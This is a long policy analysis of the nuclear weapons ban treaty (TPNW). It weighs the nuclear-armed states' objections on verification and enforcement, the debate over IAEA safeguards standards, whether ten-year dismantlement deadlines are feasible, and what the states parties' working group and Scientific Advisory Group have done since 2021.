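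The NPT, which NATO prefers to the TPNW, also has no procedure for checking whether a warhead has been eliminated. On disarmament, it only obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith. At the NPT's 2026 review conference, NATO (2026) nonetheless called it "the only credible path to nuclear disarmament" and a basis for tackling verification. NATO could fairly respond that the NPT, unlike the TPNW, sets no deadline for destroying weapons, so no state has to rely on such a procedure.

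Ford also argued that, as drafted, Article 1 would bar a nuclear-armed state that had joined the treaty from helping to remove and dismantle another country's weapons. Ford is probably right about removal. Article 1 forbids parties to receive nuclear weapons, and Article 4 lifts only the ban on possession, so Russia could not lawfully have taken in Ukraine's warheads in the 1990s if it had been a party. Helping to dismantle warheads inside the country that owns them looks lawful, because Article 1 forbids assistance only with prohibited activities. The parties could solve the removal problem by amending the treaty.

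Ford's remaining verification complaint concerned the safeguards standard for states without nuclear weapons, which some supporters of disarmament also consider too weak.

### If a state breaks the treaty

The United States also demands "swift and sure enforcement," but the TPNW sets no penalties. Under Article 11, parties in a dispute consult each other and look for a peaceful settlement, and a meeting of the parties may offer help or recommend a time limit for any procedure they agree on. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty has no procedure for taking serious violations to the Security Council, although the IAEA can still report a breach of safeguards to the Council.

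This objection would stand even if verification were perfect. Inspectors might establish within days that a state had kept ten warheads, but other governments would still have to decide how to respond to the world's only nuclear-armed state. The United States gave an example in its statement when it complained that North Korea had disregarded numerous Security Council resolutions. Other governments knew about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme but had not been able to stop it.

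Existing agreements do not solve the enforcement problem either. Any of the five permanent members can veto Security Council action against itself, and no clause in the TPNW could have changed that. Enforcement of the NPT also depends on what powerful states choose to do. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Iran and some other states at the conference protested US and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Arete News reports that the IAEA has since lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, meaning that there is now a gap in its accounting of the material. Iran says the war made inspections impossible, in which case an attempt at enforcement has made verification harder.

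A state that discovers a violation could protect itself by leaving the treaty and rearming. Ford argued that Article 17 removes this option when a state needs it most, because a party at war cannot leave. An aggressor might attack during the notice period to stop its victim from withdrawing. The clause puts an attacked state at a disadvantage if its enemy has nuclear weapons. However, a country at war also has the strongest temptation to build a bomb, and a right to leave during a war would make the ban weakest when other states most needed it. Supporters can defend the clause on those grounds, but that defence is unlikely to reassure a government with a dangerous neighbour.

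### Pressure on open societies

In Reykjavik, Ford also argued that the campaigners' boycotts, divestment and lawsuits could change policy only in free, democratic states. Ford warned that if the campaign succeeded, the democracies would disarm while Russia and China kept their weapons. Erästö reports that a Swiss government working group made a similar point in 2018, and Switzerland decided not to sign.

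This argument hardly depends on verification. The imbalance would arise because closed states had not joined the treaty, so inspectors would have no right to enter them.

The mutual route offers a partial reply, because voters who want their government to join could press it to negotiate with its rivals first. The pressure has also been much weaker than Ford feared. The Australian Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign and ratify the treaty once in government, but it has been in office since 2022 and Australia has not joined. Britain's Labour Party discussed joining in 2017, while in opposition, but it has been in power since 2024 and Britain still has its weapons. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 France announced its first increase in warheads for decades, and describes growing debate in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea about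 acquiring nuclear weapons.

The treaty has not disarmed any nuclear-armed democracy. Its supporters can cite this against Ford, but doing so also weakens their own case, because they were counting on public pressure to work in these countries.

### Security first, disarmament afterwards

The nuclear-armed states' most frequent argument is that security concerns should be addressed before disarmament. "Creating conditions for nuclear disarmament", a working paper the United States submitted to an NPT meeting in April 2018, argued that focusing on the number of weapons without addressing the security concerns behind them would advance neither disarmament nor security. That October, US representative Robert Wood told the UN that states should first address the conflicts that make deterrence necessary. He said the ban "jumps straight to the perceived solution" without doing the hard work.

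Perfect verification would remove only part of this objection. It could show a government that its rival had no nuclear weapons, but not that the rival had given up plans for a conventional invasion. The French, British and American claim that deterrence has kept the peace applies to conventional war too. Simultaneous, well-verified elimination would address the narrower fear NATO expressed in its 2020 statement, that its opponents would have nuclear weapons and NATO would not.

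Better information could also improve the conditions themselves. In 2025 France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained about an unnamed nuclear-weapon state's "significant and opaque build-up", and NATO has made the same complaint about China. If China let outsiders confirm the size of its arsenal, its rivals might still be worried, but they would not have to plan for worst-case estimates.

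In the 2018 UN debate, Egypt replied that if nuclear-armed states may attach conditions to disarmament, other states can attach similar conditions to their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the whole system will eventually collapse. Ireland said it would no longer accept the nuclear-weapon states setting the pace and agenda. Austria challenged the value of deterrence, arguing that a retaliatory strike would be irrational because it would not undo the damage of the first strike and might provoke more.

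Ford denied that the American initiative created artificial preconditions and said it was meant to speed up disarmament. But he did not specify how good relations between the major powers would have to become, so a government could always conclude that they were not yet good enough. The Ban Monitor calls the result an open-ended commitment to work towards disarmament, "seemingly in perpetuity". The supporters' stigma argument has the same weakness, since it has no timetable either.

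### The gradual approach since 2017

In 2018 the five permanent members called their gradual approach "proven" and cited deep reductions in the world's stockpiles. According to the Ban Monitor, the number of warheads did fall, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,512 at the start of 2023. But most of the cuts took place in the 1990s and early 2000s, and most came from the American and Russian arsenals.

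The number of warheads available for military use grew from 9,272 in 2017, the year the treaty was adopted, to 9,745 in early 2026. The world total is still falling slightly, but Norwegian People's Aid attributes last year's fall entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. It found no disarmament initiatives under consideration anywhere.

New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was the best evidence for the gradual approach. In its July 2017 statement against the ban, the US government cited the cap as proof of its commitment. New START expired in February 2026, and Democracy Now! described it as the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries. They have not agreed on a replacement, and their exchange of information on nuclear forces had been suspended since 2023, as Grosswald's *11th NPT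 Review Conference at UN Headquarters; First After New START Expiry* (2026) points out.

Three months later the NPT review conference in New York also failed. On 22 May, after four weeks of talks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that the parties could not agree on an eight-page final document. A major reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Viet called a third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime".

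The ban's opponents had warned that it would divide the NPT's members and make agreement harder. It may have added to the bad feeling, but other issues reportedly caused the three failures to agree: a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, the Russian occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant in 2022, and Iran in 2026.

This weakens the claim that the nuclear-armed states have a working alternative, but it does not show that the ban works better. The TPNW's conference ended in consensus six months later, without any of the nine nuclear-armed states present. Their governments could also argue that the last few years support their view, since arms control broke down as relations between the major powers got worse. But the security environment they are waiting for depends largely on their own conduct.

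### Is verification the real obstacle?

Verification appears to be a secondary concern for the nuclear-armed states. Their governments mention it only in some years, but they nearly always cite deterrence and security conditions.

| Statement | Main grounds for opposing the ban | Objection about verifying elimination |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2016 | Security conditions, lack of consensus | Yes, among several others |
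| France, UK and US, July 2017 | Deterrence, security conditions | No |
| US alone, July 2017 | Security conditions, alliances | Yes, together with enforcement |
| NATO, September 2017 | Security conditions, the NPT | No |
| Five permanent members, October 2018 | Security conditions, the NPT, legal effect | Only a general one about trust and transparency |
| NATO, December 2020 | Deterrence, security conditions, the NPT | Yes |
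| France, UK and US, October 2025 | Effectiveness, legal effect | Only a preference for a "verifiable approach" |
| NATO, April 2026 | Deterrence, legal effect | No |

NATO left the complaint out of its 2026 statement, although the parties had still not designated an authority. The omission is weak evidence, because the statement has only one sentence on the treaty. The wording of July 2017 is stronger evidence, because governments that were waiting for a better inspection system would have had no reason to rule out "ever" joining.

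America's allies Norway and Poland also oppose the treaty, even though they have no warheads to verify. The Norwegian government reviewed the question in 2018 and concluded that Norway could not join without compromising its obligations as a NATO member. Allied governments were also worried about customary law. Chatham House observed that NATO's council rarely goes into such detail on legal questions, and took this as a sign of how much the issue concerned the allies.

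States' behaviour may be a better guide than their statements to how much verification matters to them. The United States and Russia had both accepted inspections and data exchanges under New START, yet they let the treaty expire without a successor. South Africa's government decided that it no longer needed its nuclear weapons and dismantled them before any inspector arrived. Both cases suggest that the political decision comes before verification, though South Africa had no nuclear-armed rival as a neighbour and so had less reason to worry about other countries' compliance.

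Verification is therefore probably not what keeps these nine states out of the treaty today. It could become the main obstacle later if two rivals both wanted to disarm but neither could be sure the other was complying. Ford's argument would then matter a great deal, and the treaty's parties would regret not having prepared an answer to it.

Future evidence could change this judgment. If verification were the main obstacle, the nuclear-armed states would probably describe a system they could accept and soften their opposition as the technology improved. The United States has supported technical work through the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification but has not changed its position on the treaty. The treaty's parties could test this by designating an authority and publishing detailed inspection rules. If the nine nuclear-armed states criticized specific rules, that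 would suggest verification matters more than it now appears to, whereas repeating that deterrence keeps the peace would suggest it matters less. The strongest evidence for the importance of verification would be a nuclear-armed state that had settled its main conflict and wanted to disarm, but held back only because it could not verify its former enemy's compliance.

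## The case of disarmament supporters who wanted stronger verification

Some governments that wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and helped negotiate the treaty thought its verification too weak. The Netherlands, Switzerland and Sweden all took part in the 2017 conference. Switzerland and Sweden voted for the text and the Netherlands against it, but none of the three has joined. Their most specific complaint is that the treaty lets some members keep an older type of IAEA safeguards that can miss secret nuclear work. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, made the same complaint in *Safeguards challenges in the nuclear weapons ban* (2017), soon after the vote, and has pressed it ever since.

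### Three governments that took part

The Dutch government abstained from the October 2016 UN vote to open negotiations, but said in its statement on the vote, *Stemverklaring van Nederland bij de Verenigde Naties* (2016), that it supported a binding prohibition as one element of a world without nuclear weapons. After the final vote in July 2017, the Netherlands told the conference that it could not sign a treaty that was incompatible with its NATO obligations, had inadequate verification provisions or undermined the NPT, and in its view the text had all three faults.

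The Dutch called the text "in essence, not verifiable". They wanted it to leave more room for future developments in verification and to encourage members to join technical work on it. The demand for more room is hard to understand, because Article 4 leaves the verification of disarmament almost entirely open. Their more precise complaint was that the safeguards standard was already too low for the IAEA to conclude that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

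The Netherlands (2022) repeated much of this as an observer at the treaty's first meeting. It stayed away from the second meeting in 2023 and voted against a UN resolution on the treaty in 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Better inspections alone would not change its position, because it hosts an estimated 10 to 15 American nuclear bombs at Volkel air base, which Article 1 forbids. During the negotiations the Dutch proposed a clause to temporarily reconcile the ban with their NATO commitments, but most delegations rejected it.

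Switzerland voted for the treaty, but its explanation of vote raised "substantial concerns" that some provisions could not be effectively verified and that those on safeguards might erode efforts to raise standards. The Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) then led a government working group on whether to join. In its report, *Bericht der Arbeitsgruppe zur Analyse des UNO-Kernwaffenverbotsvertrags* (2018), the group welcomed the decision not to create new verification measures for the treaty's prohibitions, since these would have duplicated existing ones. But it considered the failure to require the Additional Protocol one of the treaty's greatest weaknesses.

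The Swiss parliament voted for joining the treaty, but the government decided against it in 2018, 2019 and March 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Switzerland*. By 2024 the government's reasons had changed. *Update on the report of the working group* (2024), from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), still treats the lack of an Additional Protocol requirement as a shortcoming. But it finds that the treaty has not damaged the NPT as the Swiss had feared it would, and gives most weight to the war in Ukraine and cooperation with NATO.

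Sweden proposed about 20 amendments during the negotiations, and the conference rejected most of them. Sweden still voted for the treaty, but said it was disappointed that the Additional Protocol was not the treaty's standard. The foreign minister, Margot Wallström, then asked the diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin to study the consequences of joining. His report, *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen* (2019), advised Sweden not to sign or join the treaty in its present form.

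Lundin's criticism of verification went beyond safeguards. The treaty bans nuclear tests but does not require members to join the 1996 test ban treaty, which has its own monitoring system. The ban treaty has no independent means of checking compliance and relies largely on what states have agreed under the NPT. Lundin compared it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiators spent years trying to make it credible almost from the start.

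The inquiry was controversial, and the campaign group ICAN questioned its methods and transparency in *The Swedish TPNW inquiry*. But the government reached the same conclusion as the inquiry, and in July 2019 Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being, according to AFP's *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty* (2019). Defence probably mattered more than verification here too. Lundin had warned that joining the treaty would rule out NATO membership, and Sweden joined NATO in March 2024. The FDFA now considers the question politically "off the table" in Stockholm.

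### What the older agreement can miss

In the 1970s and 1980s, the IAEA mainly checked whether states had declared their nuclear material correctly, and it had no real means of finding activities they had not declared. Carlson (2021) writes in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Safeguards Standard* that people assumed most countries could not run a wholly secret programme.

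Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme even though it belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but inspectors discovered the secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. The IAEA's governing board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997.

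A comprehensive agreement already covers all of a state's nuclear material, so a state that secretly enriches uranium is in breach with or without the Additional Protocol. But much of the work towards a bomb involves no nuclear material. A state that has only the older agreement does not normally have to tell the IAEA about:

- research on enriching uranium or separating plutonium, as long as it uses no nuclear material
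- workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment
- the location and capacity of its uranium mines
- its plans for developing its nuclear industry over the next ten years.

The Additional Protocol requires the state to report all of these. It also gives inspectors access to more places, often at a day's notice or less, and lets them take environmental samples there.

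If a government with only the older agreement wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly, it could make centrifuge parts in an ordinary-looking factory and test the machines empty without breaking its reporting duties. It would break them, at the latest, when it put uranium into the machines without telling the IAEA. By then it would have done much of the engineering, and inspectors might not know where to look. The older agreement allows the IAEA to request a special inspection, but only if the agency already has a reason to suspect something.

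Some states have to report even less. A "small quantities protocol" suspends part of the comprehensive agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The original version requires no initial report on the material a state has, and it suspends routine inspections. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, eight of the treaty's parties still had that version at the end of 2025, including Guyana, Samoa, and Trinidad and Tobago. None of the eight has a nuclear facility, so the immediate danger is small.

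### Two standards in one treaty

The IAEA says it can give the "credible assurance" required by Article 4 only where a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Article 3 does not require this assurance.

| State joining the treaty | Safeguards it must have | Could the IAEA give assurance about undeclared material? |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons and no safeguards agreement | A comprehensive agreement within 18 months | No |
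| No weapons, comprehensive agreement only | The agreement it already has | No |
| No weapons, Additional Protocol in force in January 2021 | Both agreements | Yes |
| Destroyed its weapons after 7 July 2017, then joined | An agreement that provides this assurance, within 18 months | Yes |
| Still has weapons | The same, but talks can wait until it completes its elimination plan | Yes, but only after it has disarmed |

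Article 4 does not name the Additional Protocol, which has caused some confusion. After a participant at a conference in Seoul pointed out the omission, Carlson (2018), in *The Ban Treaty and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, explained what the article requires. The article's wording closely follows the IAEA's description of what a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol achieve together.

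Carlson thinks the lower standard in Article 3 works against disarmament, because a nuclear-armed state will not give up its weapons while countries it suspects of wanting a bomb refuse the strictest inspections. The problem would grow as arsenals shrank. Carlson also fears that governments without an Additional Protocol will cite the treaty as proof that they do not need one.

As further evidence, Carlson noted in 2021 that none of the IAEA's findings of safeguards violations had involved a state with an Additional Protocol. But a government with something to hide is less likely to accept the protocol, so this record does not show how well the protocol deters cheating.

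Carlson also objected to the delay in safeguards for states that join while still armed, because such a state could make new weapons while destroying old ones. Carlson wanted safeguards in force within 18 months of joining.

### The defence of Article 3

Eirini Giorgou gave the fullest reply in *Safeguards Provisions in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018). Giorgou, who helped run the safeguards negotiations as a member of the Irish delegation, describes three camps. One wanted to make the Additional Protocol compulsory. A second, made up of a few states, would accept only the comprehensive agreement. The third wanted a short treaty with no safeguards provisions. Article 3 was the compromise. Opponents of a higher standard rejected even wording that "encouraged" states to adopt one.

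Giorgou does not name these opponents. Carlson cites Brazil and Egypt as countries that call the protocol voluntary under the NPT. Some states with this view say they will not accept the protocol until the nuclear-weapon states meet their own disarmament obligations. Brazil and Egypt are therefore plausible opponents in 2017, but this does not prove that they blocked it.

Giorgou's main legal argument is that the NPT does not require the Additional Protocol either. The critics cite the NPT's 2010 review conference, which agreed that the protocol should apply everywhere once nuclear weapons have been eliminated. Lundin infers that as many states as possible should adopt it before then. Giorgou replies that the same conference only "encouraged" states to adopt the protocol, while using stronger language about comprehensive safeguards agreements. Giorgou is right that the TPNW does not contradict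 the NPT. But states negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, long before the discoveries in Iraq, whereas the TPNW's negotiators in 2017 knew what the older safeguards could miss.

Some delegations also argued that the conference had no mandate to make a voluntary standard compulsory. This is unconvincing, since the conference did almost exactly that for former nuclear-armed states in Article 4. Giorgou defends treating these states differently by arguing that a country that has built nuclear weapons could more easily hide material or rebuild its programme. That is a good reason to be strict with them, but it does not explain why other countries should have weaker checks than the IAEA can offer.

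The argument that Article 3 sets a minimum standard is stronger, because the NPT has no rule against abandoning an Additional Protocol. A party that left the NPT would also still be bound by its safeguards obligations under the ban treaty.

However, Carlson noticed in 2017 that the minimum in Article 3 refers to the safeguards obligations in force when the treaty itself took effect, not when each state joined. Carlson assumed that this was a drafting mistake. Six parties, including Bolivia and Timor-Leste, have brought an Additional Protocol into force since September 2021. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's reading of the date, Article 3 does not oblige them to keep it.

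Giorgou says the negotiators considered full safeguards impracticable for states that join while armed, as long as their weapons programmes were active. They could not agree on whether the IAEA's mandate allowed it to monitor dismantlement, and they expected resistance from its governing board. Each elimination plan could include temporary safeguards, but this answers only part of Carlson's complaint, because civilian reactors and fuel plants could be safeguarded from the start without exposing warhead secrets.

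### A standard that the treaty did fix

Critics of the safeguards in Article 3 mostly object that the negotiators settled on too low a standard, not that they deferred verification. Carlson would have preferred the treaty to make only a general commitment to rigorous checks, without specific verification provisions, which would have left more for later. The Swiss working group was also content for the treaty to have no verification system of its own. The Dutch charge that the treaty is "not verifiable" and Lundin's comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention do apply to deferral.

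This mistake may be harder to correct than an omission. The parties can fill the gaps in Article 4 at one of their meetings, but they would have to amend the treaty to raise the minimum in Article 3. Lundin suggested that a meeting of the parties instead make a political decision to declare the Additional Protocol obligatory for members. The FDFA reports that the first meeting did not discuss the protocol, and expects strong resistance to any attempt to raise standards. Similar resistance might have defeated Carlson's general commitment in 2017, since the opponents rejected even mild encouragement.

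States can also adopt the protocol on their own, and some have. According to Carlson, 19 of the treaty's 56 parties (34%) did not have one in force in November 2021. By the end of 2025, the share had fallen to 28% (21 of 74), according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Five of the 21 had signed a protocol but not brought it into force: Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, Nauru and Sierra Leone. The IAEA's board had approved one for Sri Lanka, and the other 15 had taken no steps. The treaty has gained one party since then, so the number may have changed slightly.

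Only two of the 21, Malaysia and Venezuela, have nuclear facilities. Worldwide, ten states without nuclear weapons have such facilities but no Additional Protocol in force. Six of these are entirely outside the treaty: Argentina, Belarus, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Carlson (2026) still wants every state to adopt the protocol, and argues that concessions to Saudi Arabia weaken the case for Iran to accept stricter verification.

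The remaining two, Algeria and Brazil, have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Brazil, which enriches uranium, could ratify the treaty and meet its obligations under Article 3 without ever accepting the Additional Protocol.

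## What the states parties have built since 2021

The negotiators of Article 4 left verification to the states parties, who have met four times since the treaty took effect, in Vienna in June 2022 and in New York in 2023, 2025 and 2026. They have set deadlines, formed a working group and a scientific panel, and gathered a good deal of research. There is no public sign that they have designated a competent international authority or agreed on rules for its inspectors.

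### The Vienna decisions

The treaty required the first meeting only to set deadlines. The meeting gave states ten years to destroy their weapons, with up to five more on request, and 90 days to remove foreign ones.

Actions 15 to 18 of the Vienna Action Plan deal with Article 4. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, Action 15 commits the parties to discuss the authority between meetings, and Action 16 has them name contact points for that work. The parties also promised to work out the requirements for a state that wants its deadline extended, according to ICAN's *TPNW Informal Working Group*.

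Action 18 commits the parties to "advancing and supporting progress on nuclear disarmament verification", but warns that verification is neither an end in itself nor a substitute for disarmament. The warning makes sense because governments can fund verification research for decades without dismantling any weapons. Action 37 calls for cooperation with the IAEA and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear tests.

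None of these actions requires the parties to choose an authority by a set date. To continue the work, the meeting created an informal working group on Article 4, open to every party, and a Scientific Advisory Group.

### Whether ten years is long enough

The physicists Moritz Kütt and Zia Mian had arrived at a ten-year deadline in 2019, in *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction*. They worked out how long states would take to dismantle today's arsenals at rates similar to those of the past.

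The Ban Monitor estimates that the United States dismantled 184 warheads in 2022 and had 1,512 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement in January 2023. At that rate, dismantling the retired warheads would take about eight years (1,512 ÷ 184 = 8.2). If the United States joined the treaty and kept the same pace, it would spend most of its allotted ten years on those warheads.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated at the time that the United States had about 5,200 warheads, with about 3,700 of them still in the military stockpile. The country would have to dismantle about 520 a year to eliminate them all in ten years.

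| Pace of dismantlement | Warheads a year | Years to eliminate 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate in 2022 | 184 | 28 |
| Rate needed with the full five-year extension | 347 | 15 |
| Rate needed for the ten-year deadline | 520 | 10 |
| Rate needed if agreeing on a plan uses up the first two years | 650 | 8 |
| Average rate from 1994 to 1999 | 932 | 5.6 |
| Best year of that period (1995) | 1,393 | 3.7 |

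The figures for the 1990s come from the US government and are given by fiscal year. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads in each of four of those six years, but only 206 in 1999. The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group's *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025) notes that the United States has released dismantlement figures going back to 1994, and describes it as more transparent about its stockpile than the other nuclear-armed states.

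The deadline would therefore require dismantling warheads at nearly three times the 2022 rate, but only a little over half the average rate of the 1990s. The United States could probably manage this. Its weapons workers now spend much of their time maintaining and refurbishing warheads that will stay in service, and they could dismantle warheads instead if the country were disarming. But no international inspectors watched the work in the 1990s, and checking each warhead would slow it down. The government would also need time to hire and train people.

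Russia is harder to judge because it publishes nothing about its dismantlements. The Ban Monitor estimates that Russia dismantled about 100 warheads in 2022 and had 1,400 more awaiting dismantlement. With an inventory of roughly 5,900, it would need to dismantle 590 a year, about six times its recent pace. The smaller arsenals are less of a problem. China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Scientific Advisory Group, and would have to dismantle 60 a year.

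The Ban Monitor says ten years might be enough to dismantle even the two largest arsenals. The arithmetic supports this, but it covers only the physical work. If the United States and the authority spent four years arguing over the plan, it would have to dismantle about 870 warheads a year for the remaining six. An authority with its procedures ready could save some of that time.

### The working group on Article 4

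Mexico and New Zealand co-chaired the working group at first. ICAN lists five meetings of the group between November 2022 and September 2023. Four were in 2023, although the Ban Monitor had expected about one a month that year. The group also drew up key questions about verification in 2023. At the second meeting of states parties, held in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2023, the parties received the co-chairs' report, renewed the group's mandate and replaced Mexico with Malaysia as co-chair.

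Malaysia and New Zealand had more to report at the third meeting, in March 2025. According to the United Nations transcript (2025), New Zealand's representative, Nicholas Clutterbuck, called developing verification rules a "multi-year mission" that the group had to break into achievable steps. He said every expert the co-chairs had consulted believed disarmament could be verified without compromising safety or security or spreading weapons secrets. The group favoured a system as simple and flexible as possible, though it expected inspections to be highly intrusive.

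The co-chairs described one possible model, developed by experts at UNIDIR and Princeton. It focuses on *fissile material*, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible. The disarming state would first declare how much fissile material it had. It would move all the material into a secure area under IAEA monitoring and open the rest of its weapons complex to inspectors, who would confirm that no warheads or fissile material remained there. The state would then dismantle its own warheads according to the agreed plan. Inspectors from the treaty's authority would measure the material as the state diluted and disposed of it, and compare the running total with the original declaration.

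The advantage of this approach is that inspectors would never have to see a warhead's design, but it relies on the state's declaration being complete. If a state left out some of its plutonium at the start, the accounts could still balance while the missing plutonium sat in an undiscovered store. Inspectors would then depend on searches of the rest of the complex and of places outside it.

This model also divides the authority's work between the IAEA, which would monitor the fissile material, and a separate inspectorate, which would check the dismantlement plan and the final accounts. Austria also wanted to build on existing organisations. It reminded the meeting that the IAEA had checked the end of South Africa's weapons programme, and proposed designating the CTBTO to verify the treaty's ban on nuclear tests. Austria hoped the Review Conference would agree to this as a "key deliverable".

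The Austrian proposal would be the cheapest step available, since the CTBTO's sensors are already running. It would also partly answer Lundin's complaint that the treaty has no independent way to check compliance. But the CTBTO would presumably need the consent of its own members, which include Russia, China and the United States. It would monitor for explosions, so the parties would still need another body to oversee the elimination of warheads.

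New Zealand also paid for research. Kütt, who works at the University of Hamburg, studied which elements of a weapons programme a state would have to eliminate. Nick Ritchie of the University of York led a larger project on the terms that the treaty leaves undefined. The University of York's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Project* lists five questions:

- what "verifiable" elimination means
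- what "irreversible" elimination means
- what counts as a nuclear weapons programme
- what it means for a state to "cooperate"
- what form the authority could take.

Each question has its own report. Ritchie and Tom Shea wrote the one on the authority, and Marnie Lloydd wrote the one on cooperation in international law.

New Zealand gave the 2025 meeting an early result on irreversibility. No country can forget how to build a bomb, so disarmament can be irreversible only in a practical sense, if rearming is made as slow, expensive and difficult as possible. The researchers studied examples including France's closure of the plants that made its weapons material and the removal of nuclear weapons from Britain's Royal Air Force. The definition is sensible and negotiators could use it, but they would still have to decide how slow rearming must be.

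The co-chairs did not say how much confidence verification should provide either. They expected the parties to negotiate the degree of assurance with each disarming state, depending on how complex its programme was and how willing it was to cooperate. They also adopted Philippe and Mian's idea of active reassurance, so the parties are preparing mainly for a sincere state. If a less sincere state applied, the authority would have no agreed minimum level of assurance to insist on.

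The meeting renewed the group again. The United Nations' *Rapport de la troisième Réunion des États Parties* (2025) records that Malaysia and the Philippines became co-chairs and that the mandate still concerned the "future" designation of an authority. The parties had also used the word "future" in 2022. The meeting's 40-paragraph declaration called for the "total, verifiable and irreversible" elimination of nuclear weapons but did not mention the authority.

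### The Scientific Advisory Group

The states parties have set up a scientific advisory group, which the parties to earlier nuclear weapons treaties never did. *The Scientific Advisory Group* (Lewis and Mian, 2025) traces the idea to a 2019 proposal by researchers at Princeton. The group began work in February 2023 with 15 experts. The parties nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity. Their fields range from nuclear engineering and verification technology to meteorology and public health. The group has also started a wider network of scientists, which had 24 members in late 2025.

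The group also works on subjects other than verification, and its most visible success has been a new UN study of the effects of nuclear war, the first since 1989. The group recommended the study in 2023, and the General Assembly agreed the following year, with only France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed. A panel of 21 scientists started work in 2025 and is due to report in 2027.

The group's advice on verification has been more modest. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) summarises what the group told the March 2025 meeting. It asked the parties to clarify the "end point" of elimination, the stage at which a weapons programme no longer exists or has been fully converted to other uses. It also asked for work on the safeguards agreement that Article 4 requires of a former nuclear-armed state.

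An authority would need both answers before it could certify anything. If a state had dismantled its last warhead but still employed the designers, kept the test data and ran a reactor that once made plutonium for bombs, inspectors might disagree about whether its programme was finished. Nearly eight years after the conference adopted the treaty, the treaty's scientific advisers were still asking the parties to decide when a programme counts as finished.

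The group also noted that in December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on a possible Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. Mian and Kütt suggested that the treaty's parties think about what tasks to give it. A UN group could include specialists from the nuclear-armed states, who know how warheads are handled but have stayed away from the treaty's own meetings. Their governments would be more likely to trust methods they had helped develop, although they could also slow the work down.

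The treaty's parties rely on a small number of experts. Mian advised the negotiators in 2017, wrote about the deadline with Kütt, defended the treaty's approach with Philippe in 2022 and became a co-chair of the advisory group. Kütt is a member of the group and did one of the two research projects for New Zealand. They are serious scientists, but they have supported the treaty's approach for years, so the parties would benefit from having sceptics test it.

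The parties could ask for such a test themselves. Under its mandate, the group must assess the technical merit of any proposed method if a meeting directs it to. For example, it could take an imaginary country with 200 warheads, two reactors and incomplete plutonium records, and estimate how much hidden material inspectors would probably miss.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The first Review Conference was a natural occasion for decisions on verification. It was due to review how the parties had carried out the Vienna Action Plan, according to ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference*. Ritchie planned to present the York reports there, and the Scientific Advisory Group had also promised a report. As the conference opened on 30 November, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that governments were seeking disarmament verification and help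 for people harmed by nuclear weapons.

Arete News reports that the states parties agreed to establish an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

The outcome on verification is less clear. Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese disarmament campaigner, says the conference made progress on verification, among other areas (Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*). That progress could range from another mandate for the working group to agreed principles for inspections, and only the text of the nine decisions can show what the parties agreed. Another mandate is more likely, given the parties' record at their three earlier meetings.

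The conference probably did not designate an authority either. Designating one would have been the biggest step under Article 4 since Vienna, yet Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* does not mention it. The passages Jiji quotes from the declaration attack the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and promise "concrete action and dialogue" with states inside and outside the treaty.

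The states parties have still not created a trust fund for people in Kazakhstan or Kiribati, where nuclear powers once tested their bombs, even though such a fund requires no warhead secrets. This delay helps to explain the one over verification. Money is probably part of the problem in both cases, although supporters usually say that they cannot design inspections without the nuclear-armed states.

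### Should there be an authority by now?

The lack of an authority is easy to defend on grounds of cost. Under Article 9, a disarming state should pay for its own verification, but no such state exists yet, so the current parties, many of them small or poor, would have to fund any inspectorate set up today. It might have nothing to inspect for decades, and its best people would leave for organisations with inspections to do. The parties might also choose the wrong kind of body, since an agency designed to check North Korea's few dozen warheads could be badly suited to Russia's thousands. The Ban Monitor expects the parties to agree on a general model of verification first and designate an authority afterwards, which seems the right order.

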